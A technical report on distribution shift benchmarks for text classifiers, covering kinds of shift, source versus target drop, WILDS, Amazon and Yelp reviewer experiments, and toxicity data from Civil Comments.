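# Distribution shift benchmarks for text classification and language models

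## What a shift benchmark for text measures

A distribution shift benchmark for text is a collection of labelled datasets that measures how much accuracy a text classifier loses on texts from a different source than its training data. A text classifier assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories, such as positive or negative for a product review, or toxic or harmless for a comment. Developers usually test a classifier on examples set aside from the same collection as the training examples. In use, however, it has to label reviews of products that did not exist during training and comments by people who write differently. Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues (2026), in *Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift*, regard such changes as natural in text classification because people keep finding new things to talk about.

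A difference of this kind between training data and test data is a distribution shift. Test data from the same source as the training data is in-distribution (ID), and test data from a different source is out-of-distribution (OOD). The loss is calculated by subtracting OOD accuracy from ID accuracy, but the change of source may not be its only cause. The OOD text may also be harder, its labels may follow different rules, or it may have been chosen because models fail on it.

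### From pretrained model to classifier

Nearly all the classifiers in these benchmarks start as pretrained language models, which are neural networks trained to predict missing or next words in a very large body of text. There are three common ways to turn such a model into a classifier.

In fine-tuning, a developer typically adds a small output layer that produces one score per category, then continues training on labelled examples of the task. The standard version, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the average loss over the training examples, without treating any group or source differently. Neither zero-shot prompting nor in-context learning changes the model's parameters. In zero-shot prompting, the model receives an instruction and the text to classify, such as a review and a request to call it positive or negative, and its answer is used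 as the label. In-context learning adds a few solved examples to that prompt.

Whether a model is fine-tuned or prompted affects what "shift" can mean. With a fine-tuned classifier, researchers can compare the test data with a labelled training set. With in-context learning, the only labelled examples are the few in the prompt, and with zero-shot prompting, researchers can compare the test data only with the pretraining text.

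### Why a random split hides shift

Researchers usually make a test set by shuffling the labelled collection and holding back part of it, perhaps a fifth. Both parts then have the same distribution, so the test can check that the model has not merely memorised its training examples, but it can't show how the model performs on text from a different distribution. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) describes how shuffling individual sentences puts sentences from one document on both sides of the split. The training and test sets then share the writer's favourite phrases and the names in the story.

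Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, measured this on seven language tasks. They compared scores on random splits with scores on new samples from similar sources, such as tweets from the following day or headlines from a later year. Performance was worse on the new samples for all seven tasks. For most tasks, the score was the share of a random guesser's errors that the model removes, (p − b) / (1 − b), where p is the model's accuracy and b is the guesser's. This score fell from 0.68 to 0.62 for sorting news headlines by genre, from 0.96 to 0.93 for tagging words with their part of speech, and from 0.81 to 0.45 for detecting whether two neighbouring words had swapped places.

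Søgaard and colleagues also tried to imitate the effect of new samples without collecting any. One split put the longest sentences in the test set, and another searched for a cluster of test examples as far as possible from the rest. The long-sentence split still overestimated performance on the new samples for five of the seven tasks, and the far-cluster split did so for four. So random splits overestimate performance on new data, and even splits designed to be difficult often do. It is less clear how much of the loss comes from shift. The new samples might simply be harder, and the main comparison includes no model trained on them that could test this. Søgaard and colleagues concede that differences between annotators could explain the tagging result.

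### Kinds of shift

Formally, a domain is a joint distribution P(X,Y), which gives the probability of drawing a particular text X with a particular label Y. In practice, people use the word more loosely. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) reviewed 449 papers on generalisation and found no precise definition in use. People call a set of texts a domain if they share some topic or style, for example because they come from the same product category, genre, website or writer.

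The joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

The standard types of shift correspond to the factor that changes.

**Covariate shift** changes P(X) but not P(Y|X). For example, a classifier trained on reviews of kitchen appliances might be tested on reviews of headphones, where the vocabulary is new but "arrived broken" is still a complaint.

**Label shift** changes P(Y) but not P(X|Y). Suppose a factory ships a faulty batch and the share of negative reviews jumps from 20% to 60%, but the negative reviews read just like earlier ones. A classifier trained when 80% of reviews were positive will still favor the positive label in doubtful cases, and will now be wrong more often.

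**Concept shift** changes P(Y|X), so the correct label for the same text changes. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is negative when said about software but positive about mascara. Concept shift can also happen over time. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) mentions a negative word that becomes slang for something good.

Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for what this report calls concept shift, so it helps to check the formula before comparing two papers. Under concept shift, unlike the other types, a classifier that receives only the text cannot get both cases right. Adding the product category to the input removes the contradiction and, as they point out, turns the problem into covariate shift. Real changes of source rarely involve only one type of shift. Hupkes and colleagues classify most changes of domain as covariate shift by convention,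 but note in a footnote that the labels may shift too. The set of categories can also grow, a case that Costache and colleagues survey.

Subpopulation shift needs a slightly different description. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets from several fields, treat all the data as a mixture of domains, each with a weight:

P_train = Σ q_d(train) · P_d  and  P_test = Σ q_d(test) · P_d

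If the test domains, such as new hospitals, reviewers or websites, do not occur in training, the problem is domain generalisation. If every test domain occurs in training and only the proportions differ, it is subpopulation shift. For example, suppose a toxicity classifier is 95% accurate on comments that do not mention religion and 60% accurate on those that do. If comments that mention religion make up a tenth of the data, overall accuracy is 91.5%. On a forum where they make up half, it falls to 77.5%, although accuracy within each group is unchanged.

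### Three ways to build a benchmark

The most controlled way to build a shift benchmark is to split one dataset by metadata. For example, in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) divided Yelp restaurant reviews by cuisine, then trained models on one cuisine and tested them on another. The website and rating scale stay the same, but difficulty and the balance of labels may differ. One cuisine may attract more lukewarm reviews, whose ratings are hard for anyone to predict.

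Splits like this can also be too mild to measure much. Koh and colleagues found no appreciable drop in performance on Amazon reviews across product categories and over time, or on Yelp reviews across users and over time. They left these shifts out of WILDS, which includes only shifts that cause a large drop. That rule is sensible for a benchmark meant to encourage better methods, but it makes the average drop in WILDS a poor guide to the average drop in practice.

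The second construction pairs two existing datasets for the same task. Hendrycks and colleagues paired SST-2, which contains pithy film reviews by experts, with IMDb, which contains full-length film reviews by ordinary viewers. Both datasets label reviews as positive or negative, but almost everything else differs, including length. By the counts in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the average IMDb text is about twelve times as long as the average text in SST, the collection behind SST-2.

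Pairing datasets also changes the labelling rules, which is easy to miss because the label names match. In the Amazon data, the labels come from reviewers' star ratings. In DynaSent, one of the datasets that Yuan and colleagues pair with it, annotators supply the labels, and some of the text was written by people trying to fool a model. It is unclear whether three stars means the same as an annotator's "neutral". The datasets also had different numbers of categories originally, so Yuan and colleagues converted them to a common scheme of three.

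Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLUE-X*, required each test set to have the same label types as its training set. They gave human annotators brief instructions and a few examples from the training source, and asked them to label the OOD texts. The annotators averaged 81.3%. Their errors must come from hard items, carelessness or rules that the source examples do not convey, and a model would face at least the hard items and the missing rules. It would therefore be unfair to expect a classifier unaffected by shift to score 100%.

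The third construction is the challenge set, which researchers write or generate to expose one weakness. For example, in natural language inference (NLI), a model must decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The model may learn the shortcut of predicting entailment when the two sentences share most of their words. A challenge set for this shortcut would include pairs like "the judge thanked the witness" and "the witness thanked the judge", where it gives the wrong answer. A low score is good evidence that the model relies on the shortcut but poor evidence about its accuracy on ordinary text, because researchers decided how often such pairs appear. The problem is worse when they keep only the items that a particular model got wrong, since that model's score is then low partly because of how the items were selected.

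*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2024) concludes that not all natural out-of-domain tests give insight into robustness, while contrast sets, which are purpose-built, still show large gaps. Hupkes and colleagues found very few studies that directly compare the two kinds of data, so there is little evidence of how well results on constructed data predict results on natural data.

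### Source drop and target drop

Let S be the source domain, which supplies the training data, and T the target domain, which supplies the test data. Two letters then describe an experiment, with the training domain first. SS is the accuracy of a source-trained model on the source, ST its accuracy on the target, and TT the accuracy on the target of a model trained there. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, distinguish two quantities:

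- source drop: SD = SS − ST
- target drop: TD = TT − ST

Most of the literature reports the source drop. It changes the test data between its two terms, so it mixes the effect of the shift with any difference in difficulty between the domains. The target drop keeps the test data fixed and changes only the training data. Adding and subtracting TT in the first formula gives the relation between them:

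SD = TD + (SS − TT)

The bracket compares how well each domain's model performs on test data from its own domain. If the target domain is harder, TT is low, so the bracket is positive and the source drop is larger than the target drop.

Suppose a model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C, while a model trained on B would score 80 on B and a model trained on C would score 70 on C.

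| Shift | SS | ST | TT | Source drop | SS − TT | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 10 | +5 |
| A to C | 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | 20 | −5 |

The two shifts have the same source drop, but the model trained on A scores five points below the local model on B. On C it scores five points above the local model, perhaps because A has more examples or cleaner labels. Calderon and colleagues report that a harder target domain often explains a large source drop in real data as well.

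Measuring the target drop requires enough labelled training data from the target. If the target training set is small, TT comes out low and the target drop looks misleadingly small. Koh and colleagues argue for the same kind of comparison, with the test distribution held fixed, but they could not run it in its pure form on any WILDS dataset because a fair version needs as much target data for training as there is source data. Where feasible, they instead train on a mixture of source and target data and test on the target. This needs fewer target labels, but it may understate what a model trained only on target data could do, because one model has to fit both distributions.

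For its toxic comment and Amazon review datasets, WILDS defines the main gap as average accuracy minus accuracy on the worst-served groups or users, instead of using either version. Koh and colleagues class this with the comparisons that do not control for the difficulty of the test data.

### One number from many domains

A benchmark with many domains needs a way to summarize its scores. Average accuracy weights each test example equally, so large groups dominate it. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among a set of named groups. For the toxicity classifier above, which scored 95% on one group and 60% on the other, worst-group accuracy is 60%. If accuracy within each group stays the same, the average cannot fall below this figure, however the proportions of the groups change.

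With thousands of groups, the lowest group accuracy is a poor summary because some group will score very low by chance. WILDS therefore scores Amazon reviews by the 10th percentile of accuracy across reviewers, the level that roughly nine in ten reviewers reach or exceed. Chance still affects this measure. If a classifier had a true accuracy of 72% for every reviewer, and each reviewer contributed 50 test reviews, sampling noise alone would put the 10th percentile at about 64%. Part of the gap between the average and a low percentile therefore comes from small samples, and only the excess over that noise is evidence that the classifier serves some reviewers worse.

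Leave-one-dataset-out testing addresses a different problem, which arises when researchers pool several datasets for one task. Ordinary cross-validation splits the pool into, say, five random parts and tests on each after training on the other four, so every dataset appears in both the training and test data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) illustrates the risk with a pool of prompts in which six datasets are entirely malicious and five entirely harmless. A classifier can label a prompt "harmless" because it recognises the formatting of an email archive, without having learned anything about attacks.

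The remedy is to hold out whole datasets. Given datasets D₁ to D_K, one trains on all of them except Dᵢ, tests on Dᵢ, and repeats this for every i. Fomin took the idea from leave-one-domain-out validation, an established procedure in domain generalisation. The score on each dataset can then be compared with the cross-validation score on the same dataset. This comparison largely cancels out the difficulty of the texts, as a target drop does, but not labelling habits, because only the cross-validated classifier could learn the quirks of Dᵢ.

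### When nobody knows the training data

All of these measures assume that the model's training data is known. For a fine-tuned classifier, the labelled examples are known, but the underlying model was pretrained on far more text, which outsiders often cannot access. Hupkes and colleagues call the shift "assumed" when a study claims to test generalisation without checking how the test data relates to the training data. They found that the share of such studies rose over the five years before their 2022 review, and suspected that the main cause was the growth of huge general-purpose training corpora, many of which are not public.

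*On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) explicitly assumes that its two OOD datasets are out-of-distribution for the models it tests. A high score could therefore mean either that the model performs well on new text or that the text was not new to it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can look robust because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data. The extreme case is contamination, where the pretraining data contains the test items or their source texts. The same work counts the scoring rule as part of a language model's test distribution and lists prompt style among the things that can still shift after broad pretraining.

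One solution is to train a model from scratch on text with known properties. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small model of 25 million parameters on simple machine-written stories that should contain no spelling mistakes. The model read text one character at a time, so that a typo could not also change how words were split into tokens. Misspelled words are therefore clearly out-of-distribution for this model.

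The same researchers then put typos into exam questions for Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. With typos in 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. It is hard to call this drop an OOD effect with confidence, because a model pretrained on web text has surely seen many typos. But the researchers kept the solved examples in the prompt free of typos, so there was a verifiable shift between the examples and the questions.

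## Review sentiment across products, platforms and reviewers

Online reviews are among the oldest data used in distribution shift experiments on text. The reviewer's star rating serves as a label, and the product, date and author are usually recorded too, so researchers can change one of these at a time. Reviews have stayed popular for this reason, and the later benchmark suite BOSS also uses Amazon reviews as training data.

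In one common version of the task, the classifier sorts reviews into positive and negative. In the other, it predicts the exact number of stars from one to five, and a guess of four for a five-star review counts as fully wrong. Accuracy is usually around 90% on the first and in the 70s on the second, so scores on the two aren't comparable.

### Four product types and pivot words

Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007), in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*, built one of the standard early tests. They collected 4,000 to 7,000 Amazon reviews for each of four product types: books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. For each type, they labelled 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews and left the rest unlabelled. They wanted to adapt a classifier trained on one product type to another because people express sentiment differently about different products, and labelling reviews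 of every product is impractical.

A sentiment classifier moved from one product category to another can fail in two ways. The first is concept shift in individual words, where a word's polarity changes between categories. Blitzer, Foster and Kakade (2011) use a complaint about a "predictable" plot as their example of a negative book review. In a review of an oven thermostat, "predictable" would more likely be praise. The second is missing vocabulary. A classifier trained on book reviews has little chance to learn that "leaks" is negative, because book reviews rarely use the word to describe a defect.

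Structural correspondence learning (SCL), which Blitzer, McDonald and Pereira had introduced a year earlier, mainly addresses missing vocabulary. It relies on pivots, which Ziser and Reichart (2016), in *Neural Structural Correspondence Learning for Domain Adaptation*, define as features that are prominent in both domains and useful for the task. "Excellent" and "awful" are natural pivots for sentiment. The method has four steps:

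1. Choose pivots that are frequent in both domains and informative about the labels in the source domain.
2. For each pivot, train a linear classifier to predict from the other words in a review whether the pivot occurs in it. This needs no sentiment labels, so unlabelled reviews from both domains will do.
3. Put the weights of these classifiers into a matrix W, with one column per pivot. Factor it by singular value decomposition, W = UDVᵀ, and keep the first few columns of U as a projection θ.
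4. Represent each review x by its original word features together with the projected ones, [x, θᵀx], and train the sentiment classifier on the labelled source reviews.

If "gripping" tends to occur with "excellent" in book reviews, and "sturdy" does in kitchen reviews, their weights in W will be similar and the projection will put them close together. A classifier that has learned from book reviews that "gripping" is positive will therefore tend to treat "sturdy" as positive too, even though no labelled review in its training data contains that word. Words that change polarity between domains remain a problem, because W has only one row for each word.

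SCL is now mostly of historical interest. Pretrained language models learn similar information about which words appear in similar contexts, from far more text and without hand-picked pivots. The dataset is also dated, and Koh and colleagues note that shift datasets from this period are no longer widely used, partly because they are small. If a classifier scores 80% on all 2,000 labelled reviews of one product type, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, and it grows with a smaller test set. The equal numbers of positive and negative reviews also rule out label shift, which makes the experiment cleaner, but real product types can differ in their share of unhappy customers.

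### Cuisines, clothes and film reviews

By 2020, researchers were asking whether pretrained models lose less performance than older ones without adaptation. Hendrycks and colleagues compared several generations of classifier. The simplest was a bag-of-words model, which uses the words in a review but ignores their order. Others used word2vec or GloVe, two ready-made sets of word vectors that place words with similar uses close together. These models averaged the vectors or fed them to a neural network such as an LSTM, which reads a text word by word. The newest were BERT and RoBERTa, pretrained models that use the transformer, the network design behind most current language models.

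The shift between SST-2's short expert film reviews and IMDb's full-length amateur ones clearly reduced accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues trained every model on each dataset and tested it on both, so the target drop, which they did not report, can also be calculated from their results. The table below uses the earlier notation, and TT always comes from the same kind of model as ST.

| Model | Training → test | SS | ST | TT | Source drop | Target drop |
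|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | SST-2 → IMDb | 80.6 | 73.9 | 85.9 | 6.7 | 12.0 |
| Bag of words | IMDb → SST-2 | 85.9 | 78.3 | 80.6 | 7.6 | 2.3 |
| LSTM, word2vec | SST-2 → IMDb | 87.5 | 78.0 | 89.9 | 9.5 | 11.9 |
| LSTM, word2vec | IMDb → SST-2 | 89.9 | 63.7 | 87.5 | 26.2 | 23.8 |
| BERT Base | SST-2 → IMDb | 91.9 | 87.5 | 91.8 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| BERT Base | IMDb → SST-2 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 91.9 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
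| RoBERTa | SST-2 → IMDb | 95.6 | 92.8 | 94.3 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| RoBERTa | IMDb → SST-2 | 94.3 | 91.0 | 95.6 | 3.3 | 4.6 |

For the bag-of-words model, the target drop is 12.0 points from SST-2 to IMDb but only 2.3 from IMDb to SST-2. A model trained on IMDb is therefore nearly as good on SST-2 as one trained there, perhaps because long reviews expose it to more vocabulary. The source drop is about seven points in both directions, so it doesn't show this difference.

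When an experiment covers both directions, there is a simple way to remove the effect of difficulty. Write TS for the accuracy on S of a model trained on T. Then

(SS − ST) + (TT − TS) = (TT − ST) + (SS − TS)

The left side adds the two source drops and the right side adds the two target drops, so their averages are equal. By this average, the older models lost between about 6 and 18 points, and the pretrained transformers lost between 3 and 5. So the advantage of pretraining on this pair is not explained by one dataset being harder. Hendrycks and colleagues also doubt that the quantity of text explains it, since GloVe's vectors come from about 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and BERT's pretraining used about 3 billion.

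The results were much less striking when Yelp reviews were split by cuisine. Each model was trained on one of four cuisines (American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese) and tested on the other three as well as its own. When trained on reviews of American restaurants, BERT Base scored slightly higher on the other cuisines (91.0% to 92.0%) than on American (90.8%). Over all twelve pairs of training and test cuisines, the average loss was 0.8 points for BERT Base, 0.9 for RoBERTa and 2.5 for the bag-of-words model. As with the film reviews, these averages are the same for source and target drops, because each cuisine is the source as often as it is the target.

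Hendrycks and colleagues summarise the Yelp results by saying that pretrained transformers are typically the most robust, but the accuracy losses don't clearly show this. The word2vec LSTM and BERT Base both lost 0.8 points on average. BERT was more accurate on unseen cuisines, at about 90% against 88%, but it had a similar lead on familiar ones. The individual comparisons don't mean much either, because nearly all the published Yelp accuracies are multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests about 500 test reviews per cuisine and a standard error of about 1.3 points.

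The third experiment used Amazon reviews with one-to-five-star ratings, sampling 50,000 from each of seven categories, five for clothing or shoes and two for entertainment. BERT Base transferred well between men's, women's and baby clothing but poorly from baby clothing to music. Hendrycks and colleagues regard a shift that extreme as closer to a domain adaptation problem, where a developer would normally use some text from the target domain.

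### Product categories and years

Koh and colleagues ran a larger experiment across product categories while choosing datasets for WILDS. They fine-tuned BERT on up to a million reviews from four Amazon categories: books, films and television, home and kitchen, and electronics. The model predicted the right number of stars for 75.4% of new reviews in those categories. They then tested it on 23 categories that were not in the training data.

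BERT scored above the 75.4% it reached on books, its training category, in 18 of the 23 product categories, so most of the source drops are negative. It reached 91.2% on gift cards and scored lowest on luxury beauty products, at 69.4%. Gift card reviews are probably easier to classify than book reviews, since there is little to say about a gift card beyond whether it worked.

To control for this, Koh and colleagues trained a separate model on each target category. The model trained on clothing, shoes and jewellery scored 83.0% there, against 75.2% for the four-category model. In the notation used earlier:

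- source drop = 75.4 − 75.2 = 0.2
- target drop = 83.0 − 75.2 = 7.8

Measuring only the source drop would have shown no loss on clothing, even though the local model was almost eight points better. Clothing was unusual, though. The target drop for pet supplies was 2.0 points (78.8% against 76.8%), and most of the remaining categories showed a smaller gap or none. Koh and colleagues caution that some categories had far fewer training reviews, which would make the measured drop understate the loss. The result is therefore only weak evidence that category shift is harmless, but it better supports the conclusion that the loss varies a lot between categories.

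They also compared the four-category model with one trained on the same number of reviews, all of books. The four-category model did better on 20 of the 23 unseen categories, and its average gain across all 23 was 1.5 points. Both models were tested on the same data, so test difficulty cannot explain the difference. The biggest gain was 4.2 points, on patio, lawn and garden products. On the Kindle store, where much of the stock is books, the two models scored almost the same (73.1% and 73.2%).

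Changes over time mattered even less. A model trained to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews written between 2000 and 2013 scored 76.0% on reviews from 2014 to 2018. Training on the later period instead raised the score by at most 1.1 points in any year. In the equivalent Yelp experiment, the largest gain was 3.1 points, for reviews from 2018. Neither experiment provides much evidence about longer gaps.

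### Reviewers who are absent from training

The shift included in WILDS is a change of reviewer. The dataset, Amazon-WILDS, contains 539,502 reviews, and the task is again to predict one to five stars from the text. The training set has 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people. The OOD test set has 100,050 reviews by 1,334 other people, 75 from each. The ID test set has 75 further reviews from each of 626 people in the training set.

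These counts need a small correction because the WILDS paper is inconsistent. One of its tables lists 46,950 reviews from 662 reviewers in the OOD test set, but at 75 reviews each, that many reviews would come from 626 reviewers. The same table lists 1,334 reviewers in a validation set that draws only on the 1,252 training reviewers. The table evidently swaps the rows for the ID validation and OOD test sets. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the same data in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, and they also count 1,334 unseen reviewers in the test set. Elsewhere, the WILDS paper gives 5,008 training reviewers, four times the correct number.

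Because Koh and colleagues assigned reviewers to these groups at random, the unseen reviewers should be about as hard to predict as the familiar ones. That makes the source drop unusually trustworthy here. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, by ordinary training. It scored as follows:

| Test reviewers | Average accuracy | 10th percentile | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 74.7 | 57.3 | 17.4 |
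| Not seen in training | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 |

On Amazon-WILDS, the star-rating classifier's accuracy is lower for new reviewers than for those seen in training, by 2.8 points on average and 3.5 points at the 10th percentile. The benchmark's headline gap, between average and 10th-percentile accuracy among new reviewers, is much larger at 18.1 points. Nearly all of that gap is also present among reviewers whose other reviews were in the training data. It therefore mostly reflects how unevenly the classifier performs across people, and only slightly the effect of new reviewers. Koh and colleagues likewise attribute the gap mainly to subpopulation shift.

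The reviewers are also not typical customers. Koh and colleagues removed very long reviews and any whose text was identical to another's, then kept only reviewers with at least 150 remaining reviews. People who write that many reviews may have a more settled style, and firmer ideas about what four stars means, than someone who writes two a year.

Averages can completely hide the unevenness. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists Amazon-WILDS among the datasets where conformal prediction held up under shift. Conformal prediction outputs a set of candidate labels, such as "four or five stars", designed to include the right one at a chosen rate. That rate is normally an average over all test items, so it can stay on target even when the sets miss the right label far more often for some reviewers than for others.

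### How much of the spread is chance

Part of the spread between reviewers comes from small samples. To find out how much, suppose the true accuracy is 71.9% for each reviewer. The number of correct predictions out of 75 then follows a binomial distribution, and the standard deviation of a reviewer's measured accuracy is

√(0.719 × 0.281 / 75) ≈ 0.052, or 5.2 points.

If reviewers' accuracies differed only by chance, they would be approximately normally distributed, with the 10th percentile 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, at 71.9 − 1.28 × 5.2 ≈ 65.2%. Koh and colleagues give 65.4% for the same baseline. The observed 10th percentile is 53.8%, and individual reviewers range from 12.0% to 100.0%, so chance alone cannot produce the spread.

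The same calculation explains why a similar Yelp experiment was left out of WILDS. Koh and colleagues trained BERT on about a million reviews by 11,856 people and tested it on 1,600 new people. Average accuracy was 71.5% and the 10th percentile was 56.0%, a gap of 15.5 points that is almost as large as Amazon's. But each Yelp reviewer contributed only 25 test reviews, so chance alone would give reviewers' accuracies a standard deviation of 9.0 points and put the 10th percentile at 60.1%, even with no real differences between people.

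It is tempting to subtract these percentiles and say that chance accounts for 6.5 of Amazon's 18.1 points. That overstates its role, because independent sources of variation add as variances and not as standard deviations. A rough correction is possible if the accuracies are close to normally distributed. Dividing each observed gap by 1.28 gives the total standard deviation, and removing the chance variance leaves the real differences between reviewers:

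| Dataset | Total standard deviation | From chance | Real differences | Chance share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-WILDS | 14.1 | 5.2 | 13.1 | 14% |
| Yelp reviewers | 12.1 | 9.0 | 8.1 | 56% |

On this estimate, the 10th-percentile accuracy on Amazon would still be about 55% with unlimited reviews from each person. Chance accounts for more than half of the variance on Yelp, but the remaining spread of about eight points is not trivial. Accuracy on Yelp was no lower for unseen reviewers (71.5%) than for familiar ones (70.9%), possibly because its training set contained more than nine times as many reviewers as Amazon's.

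### Training methods aimed at the gap

If the problem comes from differences between groups, a training method that uses information about the groups might reduce it. Koh and colleagues tried three such methods, treating each training reviewer as a domain.

**CORAL** adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss when the means or covariances of the network's internal features differ between domains. The penalty is meant to make the features similar across domains, so that a classifier built on them also works on a new domain.

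**IRM**, or invariant risk minimisation, adds a different penalty. It discourages features for which the best linear classifier changes from one domain to another.

**Group DRO** (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the largest of the per-domain losses rather than their average. In practice, this gives more weight to whichever domain currently has the highest loss.

Koh and colleagues also tried reweighting the examples so that all five star ratings counted equally. None of the four methods beat ordinary training on unseen reviewers:

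| Training method | Average accuracy | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ERM) | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| CORAL | 71.1 | 52.9 |
| IRM | 70.5 | 52.4 |
| Group DRO | 70.0 | 53.3 |
| Reweighted by stars | 68.6 | 52.0 |

The differences at the 10th percentile are tiny. With 75 reviews per person, a reviewer's accuracy moves in steps of 1.33 points, so ordinary training and IRM are about one review apart. The averages are clearer evidence that the methods reduce accuracy. The failure of reweighting suggests that the low scores are not simply due to some reviewers giving the rarer star ratings.

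The design of these methods also suggests that they would struggle on this data. IRM looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every domain, and useful features of this kind may not exist if reviewers use stars differently. Group DRO gives the most weight to the training reviewer with the highest loss. If that reviewer's ratings have little to do with the text, the extra weight leads the model to fit noise.

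Scores on the leaderboard have changed little since then. Zhu and colleagues cite 54.7%, from a method called LISA, as the best 10th-percentile score among the standard DistilBERT entries. Ordinary training scores 54.2% on the same leaderboard and has a higher average, 72.0% compared with LISA's 70.7%.

### Whether the text determines the stars

The low scores could have two causes. The classifier may be missing something in how certain people write, which better training might fix, or the text may not contain enough information to recover the rating. The second is plausible, because a careful human reader could easily guess the wrong rating for two of the reviews that Koh and colleagues print. One reviewer calls a pair of shoes decent, complains that the colour fades very quickly, and gives five stars. Another says that a product works well and was easy to install, mentions one annoyance,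 and gives four.

The natural test would be to measure the target drop for the reviewers whose ratings the model predicts least accurately, but each has written too few reviews to train a model on. Koh and colleagues so acknowledge that some of the gap may come from reviewers whose ratings are hard to predict from their text.

Zhu and colleagues describe the differences between reviewers as posterior drift, another name for concept shift between domains. Suppose that, with the same text, half of all reviewers would give four stars and the other half would give five. A classifier given only that text can be right at most half the time, however well it is trained, but one also given information about the reviewer's habits could always be right.

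They prove a lower bound on this advantage. Let M be the extra information about the domain. Let γ be the smallest margin by which the informed classifier's best label beats its second best, measured in probability. Let ε be the probability that two independent draws of M for the same text lead to different best labels. Then

(lowest error from text alone) − (lowest error from text and M) ≥ γε/2

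In the example above, γ is 1 and ε is one half, so the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 25 percentage points, and the actual gain is 50. The guaranteed gain from information about the reviewer is larger when reviewers disagree often and each is predictable. If a person's ratings are close to random, both γ and the guaranteed gain are near zero.

Zhu and colleagues gave their classifier 20 other reviews by the same person, without the star ratings, alongside the review to be rated. They hoped that the reviewer's writing style would hint at how that person uses the scale. Average accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.4%, and the 10th percentile from 55.1% to 56.4%. These gains are about as large as the variation between training runs, which was 1.1 points for the baseline's average and 0.8 points for the 10th percentile with or without the extra reviews. Writing style therefore seems to reveal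 only a little about rating habits, but the habits may still be stable without showing in the prose. Giving the classifier the person's past star ratings would test this more directly.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether a large model can learn from a smaller model's imperfect labels. For comparison, Jeon and colleagues also trained the large models on the true star ratings in Amazon-WILDS, one of their text tasks. Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 billion parameters, reached 72.15%, Qwen2.5-7B 70.78% and Qwen2.5-14B 75.66%. The much smaller DistilBERT had scored 72.7% on the WILDS validation set, from which Jeon and colleagues took their test reviews.

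The large models had an advantage over DistilBERT, which makes their results even less impressive. Jeon and colleagues describe dividing that validation set at random into training and test portions. With 75 reviews per person, nearly every reviewer must appear in both, so the large models were tested on people whose other reviews had been used in training. DistilBERT was tested on new reviewers. The large models also had two disadvantages. Jeon and colleagues froze their parameters and trained only a linear classifier on top, which is weaker than full fine-tuning, and used fewer than a third as many training reviews. An 8-billion-parameter model is therefore not limited to 72%, and the 14-billion-parameter result shows that some of the remaining errors are avoidable.

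Jeon and colleagues trained their smaller models on the original WILDS training reviewers, which gives a second estimate of how much accuracy drops on new reviewers. Llama-3.2-1B scored 69.74% on reviewers from its training set and 68.17% on new ones, while Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 67.71% and 66.34%. These drops of about 1.5 points are smaller than DistilBERT's 2.8. All three models get more than a quarter of the ratings wrong even for reviewers they were trained on, so most of the errors on this benchmark have little to do with whether the reviewer is new. Jeon and colleagues report only averages, so it is still unknown whether the larger models close any of the gap for the reviewers for whom accuracy is lowest.

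## Toxic comments that mention different identity groups

Research on toxic comments usually groups comments by whom they mention, rather than by who wrote them, as in the Amazon data. Websites use the scores from toxicity classifiers to remove comments or to choose which ones a moderator should check. If a classifier is less accurate on comments that mention Muslims, a site may delete harmless discussion of Islam or leave abuse of Muslims online.

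### How an identity word becomes a warning sign

Much of this research uses data from Civil Comments, a platform for discussing online articles. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues released about 1.8 million of these comments, with toxicity ratings from crowd workers, in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). They worked at Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. A comment counted as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave the conversation. Crowd workers also recorded which identities were mentioned in 450,000 of the comments, including mentions that a keyword search would miss, such as "people who do not believe in any god".

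The crowd workers rated 8.0% of all comments as toxic, but 13.7% of those that mentioned women and 28.4% of those that mentioned gay or lesbian people. A mention of gay or lesbian people therefore raises the odds of toxicity from about 0.087 to about 0.396, a factor of about 4.6. If the other words in a comment suggest a 25% chance that it is toxic, the odds are one to three. A classifier that treats the mention as independent evidence would multiply those odds by 4.6, which raises the chance to about 60% and is enough to flag the comment at a threshold of 50%.

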